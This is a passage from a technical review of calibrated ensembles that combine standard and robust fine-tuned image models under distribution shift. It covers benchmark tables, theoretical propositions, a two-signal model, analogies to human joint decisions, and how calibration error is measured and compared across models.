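| Living-17 | 77.7% | 82.2% | 81.8% | 82.2% |
| Landcover | 55.7% | 60.4% | 59.5% | 60.8% |
| Cropland | 85.6% | 89.8% | 90.9% | 91.3% |
| CelebA | 74.5% | 76.3% | 76.9% | 77.6% |
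| ImageNet-R | 52.4% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 77.9% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 61.9% | 73.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5% | 48.2% | 52.0% | 52.3% |
| iWildCam | 61.1% | 63.0% | 65.3% | 66.3% |
| **Average, natural shifts** | 65.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 74.5% |
| MNLI | 65.5% | 77.4% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| Waterbirds | 60.4% | 88.1% | 66.9% | 81.1% |
| CivilComments | 56.8% | 84.2% | 76.0% | 71.8% |
| **Average, all 14** | 64.3% | 74.6% | 73.1% | 74.7% |

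The calibrated ensemble matched or beat the better model on ten of the eleven natural shifts, and on DomainNet, the exception, it came within about a point. Its average lead over the robust models was 2.2 points, but nearly half of that comes from ImageNet-V2, where the robust model is weaker than the standard one. Its average lead over the better model on each dataset was roughly 1.3 points. That is still useful, because nobody can tell which model is better on OOD data without labels or other evidence.

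The ensemble also did about as well as self-training, in which a model labels extra data and then trains on its own labels. Self-training reached OOD accuracies of 90.6% on Cropland, 61.0% on Landcover and 78.7% on CelebA.

On all three reversed shifts, the ensemble fell between the two models, as the theorems of Kumar and colleagues predict. In these shifts the background points to the wrong answer, so a standard model that has learned to associate water with waterbirds is worse than uninformative. On CivilComments, the ensemble scored 12.4 points lower than the robust model alone. The losses on the three shifts offset almost all of the ensemble's lead over the robust models across the fourteen test sets.

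### What calibration contributes

Calibration raised the ensemble's average OOD accuracy across the 14 test sets from 73.1% to 74.7%, and its ID accuracy from 89.4% to 90.0%. The OOD gain was very uneven. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points on Waterbirds and 7.4 on DomainNet, fell by 4.2 on CivilComments, and changed by no more than 1.3 on any other dataset. On natural shifts, even the uncalibrated ensemble averaged 1.1 points higher than the robust models. *Calibrated Ensembles*, an earlier version of the work with six datasets, found that the ensemble lost a little OOD accuracy without calibration and none with it.

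The DomainNet results suggest why calibration sometimes matters so much. Before calibration, the OOD ECE was 29.5 points for the standard model and 1.8 for the robust one, so the inaccurate and very overconfident standard model could often outweigh the better model in the average. After calibration on ID data, the OOD ECEs were 13.6 and 5.5 points. The robust model was now less well calibrated OOD, but the two ECEs were much closer together and the ensemble was more accurate.

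The other datasets partly fit this pattern. ID calibration narrowed the difference between the two models' OOD calibration errors most on DomainNet, iWildCam, Waterbirds and Landcover, the same four datasets where it raised the ensemble's accuracy most. This is weak evidence that relative calibration matters, because there are only fourteen cases, ECE ignores whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, and the size of the effect varies a lot. On iWildCam, the difference fell from 14.2 points to 0.8, but accuracy rose by only one point.

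Kumar and colleagues also tried skipping calibration and choosing the ensemble's weights to maximise accuracy on ID validation data. Average OOD accuracy was 72.1% when they combined logits and 71.8% when they combined probabilities, both lower than for the uncalibrated equal-weight average. This method gives more weight to whichever model is better on ID data, usually the standard one. On ImageNet-R, the weighted average of probabilities reached 64.0%, compared with 77.9% for the calibrated ensemble. On Waterbirds the robust model is better on ID data too, so the same method matched the robust model's 88.1% and beat the calibrated ensemble.

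The choice between averaging probabilities and adding logits mattered little on most datasets. After calibration, adding logits gave 74.4% on average, compared with 74.7% for averaging probabilities. But on ImageNet-R, adding logits gave 73.7%, 3.8 points below the robust model alone. The theorems concern added logits, so the method they describe did not match the better of the two models on this natural shift.

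Averaging any two models tends to help, so Kumar and colleagues also compared the mixed pair with pairs of the same kind, calibrated in the same way, on six datasets:

| Ensemble | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two standard models | 90.7% | 68.8% |
| Two robust models | 89.7% | 76.2% |
| One of each | 91.8% | 76.5% |

Averaging a standard and a robust model is clearly better than averaging two robust models on ID data, but only 0.3 points better on OOD data. The mixed pair was 2.2 points better on STL-10 and 1.4 points worse on DomainNet. If only OOD accuracy matters, the two pairs are about equally good.

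### The Landcover counterexample

Calibrating on ID data left the models poorly calibrated on OOD data. Over the 14 test sets, the average ECE was 11.3 points for the standard models and 6.8 for the robust ones. A simple explanation for the ensemble's success could be that the robust model is more confident on OOD data, so the average mostly follows it. This explanation is close to the average version of relative calibration. Kumar and colleagues' mean confidences seem to support it, because the model with the higher mean confidence was also the more accurate one on 13 of the 14 test sets.

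The exception is Landcover, where the standard model was about 6 points more confident than the robust model but 5 points less accurate. An ensemble that followed the model with the higher average confidence would have scored no better than the standard model, yet the calibrated ensemble was about as accurate as the robust one. A formal account needs to explain why including the more confident but less accurate model lowered the ensemble's accuracy so little.

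Kumar and colleagues say that the ensemble combines the models in a more fine-grained way than a comparison of averages can capture. As an invented two-class example, suppose the models agree on 800 of 1,000 inputs, where the standard model has 76% confidence and the robust model 64%. They disagree on the other 200, where the standard model has 56% confidence and the robust model 74%. The mean confidences are then 72% and 66%, as on Landcover, but the ensemble follows the robust model whenever the two disagree. Mean confidences alone can't show whether something like this happened on Landcover.

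On all three reversed shifts, the robust model was both more confident on average and more accurate, so the average version held, but the ensemble was still less accurate than the robust model. On Waterbirds, the robust model's mean confidence was 92.5% and the standard model's was 78.1%, yet the ensemble was seven points less accurate. The average version is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the ensemble to match the better model.

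The ensemble can also outperform both models when they err in opposite directions. On ImageNet-R, the standard model was overconfident by 5.4 points and the robust model was underconfident by 3.5, and the ensemble did slightly better than either.

### Limits and later evidence

Half of the OOD results, including all those for ImageNet and the reversed shifts, each come from a single pair of models, so differences of a few tenths of a point on these datasets mean little. The largest gains on natural shifts, on ImageNet-Sketch and iWildCam, also come from single pairs and have no measured uncertainty.

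Better training can reduce the need for an ensemble. In their fine-tuning paper, Kumar and colleagues trained a linear probe first and then fine-tuned the whole network. This single model reached 90.7% on STL-10, more than three points above the ensemble, and 82.6% on Living-17, about level with it. On Entity-30 it reached 62.3%, below the ensemble's 64.7%. The trade-off between the two kinds of model also depends on the pretrained network. With a weaker one, full fine-tuning beat the linear probe on Living-17's OOD data by 71% to 66%.

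Zhu, Cui and Zhang (2024), in *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction*, averaged zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP models. They chose the weight by in-distribution accuracy instead of using a calibration step. Over five shifted versions of ImageNet, the combination reached 60.2% accuracy, against 58.4% for the zero-shot model and 53.7% for the fine-tuned one. On STL-10, it reached 96.6%, below the zero-shot model's 98.4%.

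Zhu and colleagues then let the weight vary from image to image. The fine-tuned model counts for more when an image resembles training images that only the fine-tuned model classified correctly. This raised the ImageNet average to 61.8% and the STL-10 result to 98.4%. A fixed weight had ignored useful information about which model to trust on each image. Confidence is supposed to supply that information, but here distance to the training images that only the fine-tuned model got right improved on it.

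*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared seven fine-tuning methods and found that all except linear probing had similar OOD accuracy. Models trained with two of the other six methods may therefore differ less than the standard and robust models that Kumar and colleagues combined in 2022. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025) reports that ensembling still improves both ID and OOD accuracy when added to a newer CLIP fine-tuning method.

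*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* supports the advice to calibrate before averaging. It tested random groups of three models on eight tasks, including Living-17 and Entity-30. Temperature scaling before averaging gave a lower ECE on OOD data than scaling afterwards, but often a higher ECE on ID data. The groups were not pairs of standard and robust models, so the results support calibrating before averaging more than they support combining a standard model with a robust one.

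Ensembling helped less in a test on text. *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026) applied an ensemble of three language models to posts from a new collection, to distinguish signs of depression from suicidal thoughts. All three models and the ensemble were overconfident on these posts. The ensemble scored 0.723 on macro-F1, an accuracy-like score that counts both classes equally. The member that did best on a validation sample from the new collection scored 0.699, and the member that did best on the test posts scored 0.714. Only the ensemble's lead over the first was statistically significant.

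## Why the average works: the proof and a two-signal model

To explain their results, Kumar and colleagues prove three propositions about when an ensemble that adds two models' logits is at least as accurate as either model. The propositions explain the failures on reversed shifts, but they apply to the successes only if the shift distorts both models' confidence equally. A simple model with two signals shows how unequal the distortion can be before the ensemble stops helping.

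### The three propositions

All three propositions assume that the models' outputs are independent given the true class, on both ID and OOD data. The idea is that the standard model relies on spurious features and the robust model on robust ones, so each supplies separate evidence. Earlier theories made the stronger assumption that the two kinds of feature occupy separate parts of the input. The propositions also assume that all K classes are equally common (balanced) and that the ensemble adds the models' logits.

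Proposition 4.1 is about ID data. If both models are calibrated there, no other way of combining their outputs has a lower error than adding the logits. The proof generalises the argument for adding log-odds to K classes. If the standard model outputs s and the robust model outputs r, Bayes' rule and independence give:

probability of class k given s and r ∝ P(k given s) × P(k given r) / P(k)

Calibration means that the first two factors are the models' own probabilities, and with balanced classes the third is the same for every k. Summing the logits therefore gives the exact probability of each class. The ensemble chooses the most probable class given s and r, and no rule that uses only s and r is more accurate than that. Following one model and ignoring the other is such a rule, so the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model.

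Proposition 4.2 covers two kinds of OOD data. Features are "suppressed" if multiplying both models' logits by the same positive number τ makes both models calibrated. Satellite data might be an example, if a standard model has learned country-specific features that are less common elsewhere. The rescaled models meet the conditions of Proposition 4.1, so their sum is optimal. Dividing that sum by τ gives the original ensemble without changing any answer, so the original ensemble is also optimal.

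Features are "missing" if the standard model's logits are all zero. For instance, a model that recognises sloth bears by their shaggy manes might be tested on polar bears, which have none. When features are missing, the ensemble makes the same predictions as the robust model. By Proposition 4.2, the ensemble is at least as accurate as either model on any mixture of suppressed and missing features, because this holds on each part of the mixture.

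Proposition 4.3 covers "anticorrelated" features, where the standard model's logits must be multiplied by a negative factor to be calibrated and the robust model's by a positive one. The ensemble's accuracy then lies between those of the two models. If the ensemble and the robust model predict different classes, the standard model must have scored the ensemble's class higher than the robust model's class. On this data, a higher score from the standard model is evidence against a class, so the robust model's prediction is more likely to be right. A similar argument shows that the ensemble is at least as accurate as the standard model.

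The experiments average probabilities instead of adding logits, which makes no difference with two classes. With more classes, the argument for Proposition 4.3 still works because it uses only the order in which each model ranks the classes. The result for missing features also holds, since averaging with equal probabilities for all classes leaves the robust model's ranking unchanged. The two results that explain how an ensemble can beat both of its members, Proposition 4.1 and the result for suppressed features, do not hold with more than two classes.

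### Unbalanced classes

If some classes are more common than others, the ensemble must subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency from the summed logits, as the rule for two forecasts divides the combined odds by the odds before any forecast. Kumar and colleagues note that their OOD results then require class frequencies to be the same in ID and OOD data. If the frequencies change a lot, the ensemble can do worse than the robust model.

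Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, allow the two models to be trained on data with different class frequencies, as zero-shot CLIP and a fine-tuned version of it are. They subtract each model's log class frequencies and prove that the resulting combination has the lowest error of any combination on a balanced test set. The proof still assumes independence given the class. CLIP's developers have not released its training data, so Zhu and colleagues estimate its class frequencies from the model's predictions on labelled images.

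Zero-shot CLIP was 78.0% accurate on the third of ImageNet classes estimated to be most common in its training data, and 57.2% accurate on the rarest third. Over all classes, the corrected ensemble reached 82.8%, against 81.3% for the fine-tuned model. In a separate test with 16 training images per class, the ensemble also beat zero-shot CLIP and three prompt-tuning methods on four shifted versions of ImageNet, although its lead over zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet-R was only half a percentage point.

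A bias towards common classes adds an offset to the logits rather than multiplying them, so no scale factor can correct it. Two models that otherwise share a scale factor could still combine badly because of this bias.

### What the propositions assume about relative calibration

The conditions of the propositions amount to conditions on the two models' scale factors on the new data. In this table τ, α and β are positive:

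| New data | Standard model's factor | Robust model's factor | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed features | τ | τ | At least as accurate as both |
| Missing features | None needed (all logits are zero) | α | Same answers as the robust model |
| Anticorrelated features | −β | α | Between the two |

The first row is the scale version of relative calibration. Kumar and colleagues include this condition in the definition of suppressed features, so Proposition 4.2 shows what follows if the scale factors are equal but gives no reason to expect that they are.

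The table leaves out the case where both factors are positive but the standard model's is smaller, which may well be the most common case in practice. A natural shift can weaken spurious features without reversing them, and it is unlikely to weaken the robust features by the same proportion.

### A model with two signals

A small invented model covers the missing case. It has two equally common classes, labelled +1 and −1. The standard model receives the signal m₁ × label + noise, and the robust model receives m₂ × label + noise. The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, so m₁ and m₂ measure how informative the signals are. A model calibrated on this data gives class +1 log-odds of 2 × m × signal, where m is m₁ for the standard model and m₂ for the robust model.

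The shift multiplies the means of the two signals by r₁ and r₂ and does not change the noise. For a signal with mean r × m, the correct log-odds are 2 × r × m × signal, but the model still outputs 2 × m × signal. Multiplying the model's log-odds by r calibrates them, so r₁ and r₂ are the two models' scale factors.

The ensemble predicts +1 when m₁ × (first signal) + m₂ × (second signal) is positive. For an input labelled +1, this sum has mean r₁m₁² + r₂m₂² and standard deviation √(m₁² + m₂²). Let Φ(x) be the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 is below x. Then:

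- accuracy of the standard model = Φ(r₁m₁)
- accuracy of the robust model = Φ(r₂m₂)
- accuracy of the ensemble = Φ((r₁m₁² + r₂m₂²) / √(m₁² + m₂²))

Suppose m₁ = 1.5 and m₂ = 1, so the standard model is better on ID data, and the shift affects only the spurious signal (r₂ = 1). The robust model stays calibrated, with accuracy and mean confidence both at 84.1%. The last column of the table shows the best accuracy any combination could reach, which an ensemble achieves by first multiplying each model's logits by its true scale factor.

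| r₁ | Standard model's mean confidence | Standard model's accuracy | Ensemble's accuracy | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 93.3% | 93.3% | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 77.3% | 88.1% | 89.4% |
| 0.2 | 84.2% | 61.8% | 78.9% | 85.2% |
| 0 | 83.6% | 50.0% | 71.0% | 84.1% |
| −0.5 | 86.9% | 22.7% | 47.2% | 89.4% |

When the spurious signal falls to half its strength, the ensemble still beats both models, even though the standard model is overconfident by almost ten points. When it falls to a fifth, the ensemble is five points less accurate than the robust model, so the ensemble can fail even when no feature has reversed.

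In the row for r₁ = 0, the spurious signal is gone but its noise remains. The standard model guesses at random with a mean confidence of 83.6%, and the ensemble is 13 points worse than the robust model. This does not happen under Proposition 4.2, which defines missing features as zero logits, so the standard model's confidence drops to 1/K when its features are absent. That is a strong requirement, because neural networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. If the standard model's outputs carry no information but are not zero, the argument for Proposition 4.3 applies instead, and the ensemble cannot beat the robust model.

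### How unequal the scale factors can be

Comparing the accuracy formulas shows when the ensemble beats both models. If r₁ and r₂ are positive, it does so exactly when

1 / (1 + D/m₂) < r₁/r₂ < 1 + D/m₁, where D = √(m₁² + m₂²)

For m₁ = 1.5 and m₂ = 1, the limits are about 0.36 and 2.20. Whether the ensemble beats both models depends only on the ratio of the scale factors, r₁/r₂. With r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 1, the ratio is too low and the ensemble is less accurate than the robust model. With r₁ = 0.2 and r₂ = 0.4, both models are badly overconfident, but the ratio is 0.5 and the ensemble's accuracy is 68.1%, compared with 61.8% for the standard model and 65.5% for the robust one. The ensemble's accuracy and the size of its lead do depend on the factors themselves, and both are smaller here than at the same ratio with r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 1.

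D is always larger than both m₁ and m₂, so the lower limit is always below 1/2 and the upper limit is always above 2. In this model, the ensemble beats both of its members whenever neither scale factor is more than twice the other, however strong the two signals are, so the scale version of relative calibration only needs to hold roughly.

The same calculation shows how calibrating on ID data helps. Suppose training has inflated the standard model's logits threefold, so its scale factor is 1/3 before any shift. If the shift then halves the spurious signal, the factor falls to 1/6, and the uncalibrated ensemble gets 82.9%, less than the robust model's 84.1%. Calibrating on ID data first raises the ensemble's accuracy to 88.1%. Calibration makes the ratio equal to one on ID data, so only the shift can push it out of the range. Kumar and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the standard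 model's logits are so inflated that the ensemble's predictions match the standard model's.

### The same model in studies of human pairs

Psychologists use nearly the same model for two people who judge an image and then make a joint decision. In *What failure in collective decision-making tells us about metacognition* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2012), each person receives a noisy signal and communicates its size relative to their own noise, and the pair follows the sign of the sum. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing* gives the pair's sensitivity as (s₁ + s₂)/√2, where s₁ and s₂ are the two people's sensitivities. The pair does better than its better member only if the weaker member's sensitivity is more than √2 − 1, or about 41%, of the stronger member's. This is the lower limit above when m₁ = m₂.

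Bahrami and colleagues asked pairs of people to find a slightly brighter pattern on a screen. They report that, as this model predicts, pairs with similar sensitivities beat their better member, but pairs with very different sensitivities did not. The model assumes that a person's stated confidence combines the strength of their signal with its reliability, so their partner can't tell how much to discount an unreliable signal. A network that is overconfident on new data creates the same problem for an ensemble.

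*Does interaction matter?* (Bang, Fusaroli and colleagues, 2014) tested the rule "follow the more confident person", which is what an ensemble does on a two-class task, on 29 pairs. The rule beat the better member when the ratio of sensitivities was above about 0.6, a stricter limit than 0.41. One likely reason is that people's confidence was only weakly correlated with whether they were right (average rank correlation 0.16). When the members differed a lot in sensitivity, pairs who made their own joint decisions did better than the rule. They gave more influence to the member whose confidence was the better guide, which an equal-weight ensemble cannot do.

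Bang and colleagues also normalised the confidence ratings to remove differences in how people used the scale. This slightly helped pairs of similar reliability but harmed pairs of different reliability, probably because it also removed real differences in accuracy. Two models likewise need similar scale factors, not similar average confidence.

### When the errors are correlated

Independence given the class does as much work in these results as the scale factors do. Suppose the noise in the two signals has correlation ρ. The ensemble's accuracy then becomes

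Φ((r₁m₁² + r₂m₂²) / √(m₁² + m₂² + 2ρm₁m₂))

while each model's own accuracy stays the same. With m₁ = 1.5 and m₂ = 1, the range of r₁/r₂ in which the ensemble beats both models shrinks quickly:

| Correlation ρ | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 2.20 |
| 0.3 | 0.46 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.98 |

At ρ = 0.5, the range no longer includes 1. Two perfectly calibrated models with equal scale factors then give an ensemble with 93.2% accuracy, slightly below the standard model's 93.3%. The scale version of relative calibration alone therefore doesn't guarantee that the ensemble is at least as accurate as the standard model.

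The published accuracies suggest that the errors of real model pairs are strongly correlated. On Cropland, a two-class task, the standard and robust models of Kumar and colleagues had ID accuracies of 95.3% and 95.1%. If the classes are roughly balanced, the two-signal model with independent noise predicts 99.1% for the ensemble, but it reached only 95.6%. On CelebA, which also has two classes, the accuracies were 90.4% and 94.5%, and the ensemble reached 94.5% against a prediction of 98.0%. Noise correlations of about 0.9 for Cropland and 0.7 for CelebA would reproduce these results.

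For two equally strong signals with a correlation of 0.9, the ensemble would beat both models only if their scale factors were within about 5% of each other. But on Cropland's OOD data, the ensemble beat the robust model by 1.5 points with a standard model that was 4.2 points less accurate than the robust one. The models' errors may have been less correlated on the OOD data, which would make an ensemble more useful there. The evidence for this is weak because the standard model's OOD accuracy on Cropland has an uncertainty of almost six points.

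We can estimate the correlation instead of assuming independence. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* does this for a person and a language model by fitting a correlation between their scores along with the other parameters. But the fit needs data with known answers, and a correlation fitted on ID data may not hold after a shift.

### An exact rule for two classes

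The case-by-case version of relative calibration leads to a rule that needs none of these assumptions. Since a two-class ensemble of models A and B follows the more confident one when they disagree, it differs from B only on inputs where the models disagree and A is more confident. Let q be how often A is right on those inputs. With two classes, exactly one of two disagreeing models is right, so B is right on the remaining share, 1 − q. Hence, apart from ties:

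ensemble's accuracy − B's accuracy = P(the models disagree and A is more confident) × (2q − 1)

The ensemble's lead over A follows by swapping the two models. The ensemble beats both exactly when each model is right on more than half of the disagreements in which it is more confident. This holds for any two models and any shift, whether the ensemble averages probabilities or adds logits.

Take the earlier example of two models that disagree on 200 of 1,000 inputs, now split by which model is more confident:

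| Disagreements | Inputs | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more confident | 80 | 50 | 30 |
| B more confident | 120 | 30 | 90 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The ensemble follows A in the first row and B in the second, so it is right on 50 + 90 = 140 of these inputs. Here q is 50/80, or 62.5%. The ensemble's lead over B is 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.02, or 20 inputs in 1,000, and its lead over A is 0.12 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 60 inputs in 1,000.

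Now suppose a shift makes A more overconfident without changing any of its answers, so that A becomes the more confident model on 60 of the inputs in the second row. If A is right on 15 of these, the table becomes:

| Disagreements | Inputs | A right | B right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more confident | 140 | 65 | 75 |
| B more confident | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| All | 200 | 80 | 120 |

The ensemble is now right on 65 + 45 = 110 of the disagreements, 10 fewer than B alone. Neither model has become less accurate, but q has fallen to 46%.

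Raising A's confidence relative to B's improves the ensemble's accuracy as long as A is right on most of the inputs where the ensemble's prediction switches from B's to A's. At the best setting, each model is therefore right half the time on disagreements where the two are about equally confident. This condition applies to the two models jointly and doesn't constrain either model's calibration on the inputs where they agree. Equal scale factors guarantee it if the classes are balanced and the models' outputs are independent given the class, which is why Proposition 4.2 holds.

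In the two-signal model, the rule shows why the ensemble survives a moderate shift but not a severe one. These are the approximate numbers of disagreements per 1,000 inputs, for the same m₁ and m₂ as before:

| r₁ | Standard more confident | Standard right on these | Robust more confident | Robust right on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 167 | 103 (62%) | 146 | 127 (87%) |
| 0.2 | 205 | 77 (37%) | 214 | 193 (90%) |

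At r₁ = 0.5, the standard model is too confident but still right on most of the disagreements it wins. At r₁ = 0.2, it wins more disagreements and is wrong on most of them.

Studies of people also describe cases where q falls below one half. *How experts’ own inconsistency relates to their confidence and between-expert disagreement* models people as sampling cues about a case, with confidence that depends on how far the cues agree. The more confident answer is more likely to be right when most available cues point to the truth, and more likely to be wrong when most point away from it. According to *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching*, pairs keep relying on confidence even when it is misleading, and then do worse together than alone. A reversed spurious feature likewise makes a standard model's confidence misleading.

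### Landcover again

On Landcover's OOD data, the standard model was more confident but less accurate than the robust model, yet the ensemble did about as well as the robust model. The two-signal model produces the same pattern. At r₁ = 0.5, the standard model has a mean confidence of 86.9% and an accuracy of 77.3%, while both figures are 84.1% for the robust model. The ensemble's accuracy is 88.1%. The standard model's higher mean confidence does no harm here because the ratio of the scale factors, 0.5, is still inside the range.

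Landcover has six classes, so the disagreement rule does not apply to it exactly. But with any number of classes, the ensemble's accuracy can differ from the robust model's only on inputs where their answers differ. The ensemble was about 0.4 points more accurate than the robust model, so its new answers were right about as often as the ones they replaced. It was about 5 points more accurate than the standard model, a net gain that came from the inputs where those two differed. The standard model's extra confidence must therefore have come mostly from inputs where it did not change the robust model's answer, or where changing it did no harm on balance.

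The ensemble roughly tied with the robust model on Landcover, whereas the two-signal model predicts a clear lead for the ensemble at r₁ = 0.5. Possible reasons include a scale factor close to the lower limit for the standard model and correlated errors between the two models. The ID results favour correlation, because even there the ensemble improved on the standard model by only 0.3 points, from 76.9% to 77.2%. Deciding between these explanations would require counting how often each model was right when the two disagreed and it was the more confident one.

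With more than two classes, an ensemble can also be right when both of its members are wrong, but an overconfident member can still make it wrong when the two disagree. In *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization*, Lin, Tan and colleagues (2023) averaged the weights of a pretrained and a fine-tuned CLIP model. On the ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch images that only one of the two classified correctly, the averaged model got fewer right than the better of the two. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuned model's overconfidence.

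## How calibration changes across models when the data shift

In the two-signal model, an ensemble does well as long as a shift distorts both members' confidence by similar factors. Researchers have measured calibration on shifted data for hundreds of models, which gives some idea of whether shifts affect real models this way. Relative calibration depends on whether models keep their calibration ranking when the data change, and whether that ranking follows their accuracy.

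### Early measurements

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and tested them on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the distortion grew. The table gives the quartiles of ECE over the 80 distorted versions of each test set.

| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
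|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 5.7% | 12.7% | 28.8% | 5.7% | 10.2% | 16.4% |
| Single network, temperature-scaled | 2.2% | 4.9% | 18.0% | 3.1% | 7.2% | 12.9% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 3.1% | 3.7% | 11.0% | 2.2% | 3.2% | 5.3% |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling has a lower ECE than the ensemble at the lower quartile but a much higher one at the upper quartile, so the better method depends on how severe the shift is. When Ovadia and colleagues replaced some of the input values in an ad-click prediction task with random ones, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 9.7% to 11.3%. They concluded that better calibration on ID data does not usually carry over to shifted data.

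Ovadia and colleagues mostly compared methods applied to the same network design. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families of designs, and their results were more encouraging. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, which were then new and don't use the sliding filters of older image networks, lost calibration more slowly than older families as the distortion grew. For some models, no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated on ImageNet, and this remained true on natural shifts. Within most families, however, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ID data but better calibrated under strong distortion.

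### Why ECEs are hard to compare

Measured ECE depends on the number of bins as well as on the model. Minderer and colleagues plotted ECE against error rate for a family of temperature-scaled networks and found a nearly straight line whose slope changed sign with the number of bins. The more accurate networks looked worse calibrated with few bins and better calibrated with many.

The cause is sampling noise. Even if a model is perfectly calibrated, its accuracy in a small bin will differ from its confidence by chance, and ECE counts every such difference as an error. As an invented example, take two perfectly calibrated models, each with the same confidence on every answer, and sort 5,000 test images into bins of equal size. Their true ECE is zero, but these are the values we should expect to measure:

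| Model | 10 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|
| Always 95% confident | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| Always 60% confident | 1.7% | 5.5% |

The less accurate model looks worse calibrated, and more bins widen the difference. Minderer and colleagues give the exact bias for the squared error in a bin with n predictions. If A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and C is the confidence, then:

bias = (variance of A + variance of C − 2 × covariance of A and C) / n

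The variance of A is largest at 50% accuracy. The covariance is higher for models whose confidence better predicts whether they are right, which is another reason accurate models have a smaller bias. Since a shift usually lowers accuracy, it can raise measured ECE even when calibration has not changed. Minderer and colleagues used 100 bins for their main results but report similar results with other versions of ECE.

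Using few bins creates the opposite problem, because overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) constructs a case where binned ECE misses a substantial calibration error unless there are many bins.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, propose a measure that squares the error in each bin instead of taking its absolute value. For a calibrated model, its expected value is proportional to a proper score such as the Brier score, so a more informative model gets a lower value. On CIFAR-100, the ranking of temperature-scaled networks by the usual confidence-based ECE reversed when the number of bins increased from 5 to 2,000, while the ranking by the new measure stayed stable. The guarantee covers only models that are close to calibrated, and the paper tests the measure without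 a shift. It therefore does not settle how to rank models that a shift has made badly overconfident.

Accuracy also limits ECE more directly. A model with 90% accuracy can have an overconfidence gap of at most 10 points, while a model with 15% accuracy can have a gap of up to 85 points. If a shift makes two models overconfident at every confidence level and they have the same mean confidence, their ECEs differ by exactly as much as their accuracies. This arithmetic probably explains some of the strong correlation that Minderer and colleagues found between accuracy and calibration on shifted data.

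### Whether models keep their order

*Beyond Accuracy* directly compared rankings of 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features. For each of four satellite and aerial image datasets, the researchers kept the encoders fixed, trained only a last layer on clean images, and then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five strengths. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. Without ties, a share (1 + τ)/2 of encoder pairs is in the same order in both rankings.

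| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images, accuracy under medium cloud | 0.39 | 70% |
| ECE on clean images, ECE under medium cloud | 0.07 | 54% |
| Accuracy on clean images, ECE under medium cloud | 0.27 | 64% |
| ECE under medium cloud, ECE under the heaviest cloud | 0.72 | 86% |

Of two encoders, the one better calibrated on clean images was therefore barely more likely than not to be better calibrated under cloud. Accuracy rankings were more stable under cloud but not under sensor noise, where τ for accuracy was 0.05 at medium strength.

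Part of this instability may be noise. The encoders were almost tied on clean images, with average ECEs of 3.4% for those pretrained on satellite or aerial images and 3.8% for those pretrained on ordinary photographs. Three of the four test sets had only about a thousand images, so chance could easily decide the order of two encoders. Under the heaviest cloud, ECEs ranged from 32% to 82%, and these large differences were fairly consistent between medium and heavy cloud. But they depended partly on the kind of shift: the Swin-Tiny encoder was the best calibrated under medium cloud, with an ECE of 9%, but only average under motion blur. A theory that predicts relative calibration would therefore need information about the shift itself, because calibration on clean data is a poor guide to how models will compare under shift.

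A ranking by ECE can also change because ECE ignores the direction of an error. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (*Beyond Overconfidence*, 2025) tested six ImageNet models on 97 shifted versions of the dataset. Three newer models (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) were underconfident on ImageNet, while the older ones tended to be overconfident. Shifts raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups. On ImageNet-V2, this rise lowered the newer models' ECE by 2.2 to 3.7 points and raised the older models' by 1.6 to 5.1 points. The ranking by ECE changed, but the older models had larger overconfidence gaps both before and after the shift.

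However, the newer models moved only slightly towards overconfidence while the older ones moved further, so the difference between their gaps grew. The newer models' advantage seems to come from their training rather than their design. After Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ConvNeXt and BEiT on images of skin lesions, distortion raised these models' ECE too.

### Whether the order follows accuracy

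For models of the same family, the results support the average version of relative calibration, in which higher mean confidence goes with higher accuracy. When Minderer and colleagues compared different sizes of a model on distorted images, ECE varied much less between sizes than the error rate did. On ordinary ImageNet images, one of their pairs of models differed by 8 points in accuracy and 0.9 points in ECE. If both models were overconfident at every confidence level, or both were underconfident, the more accurate one had a mean confidence 7 to 9 points higher.

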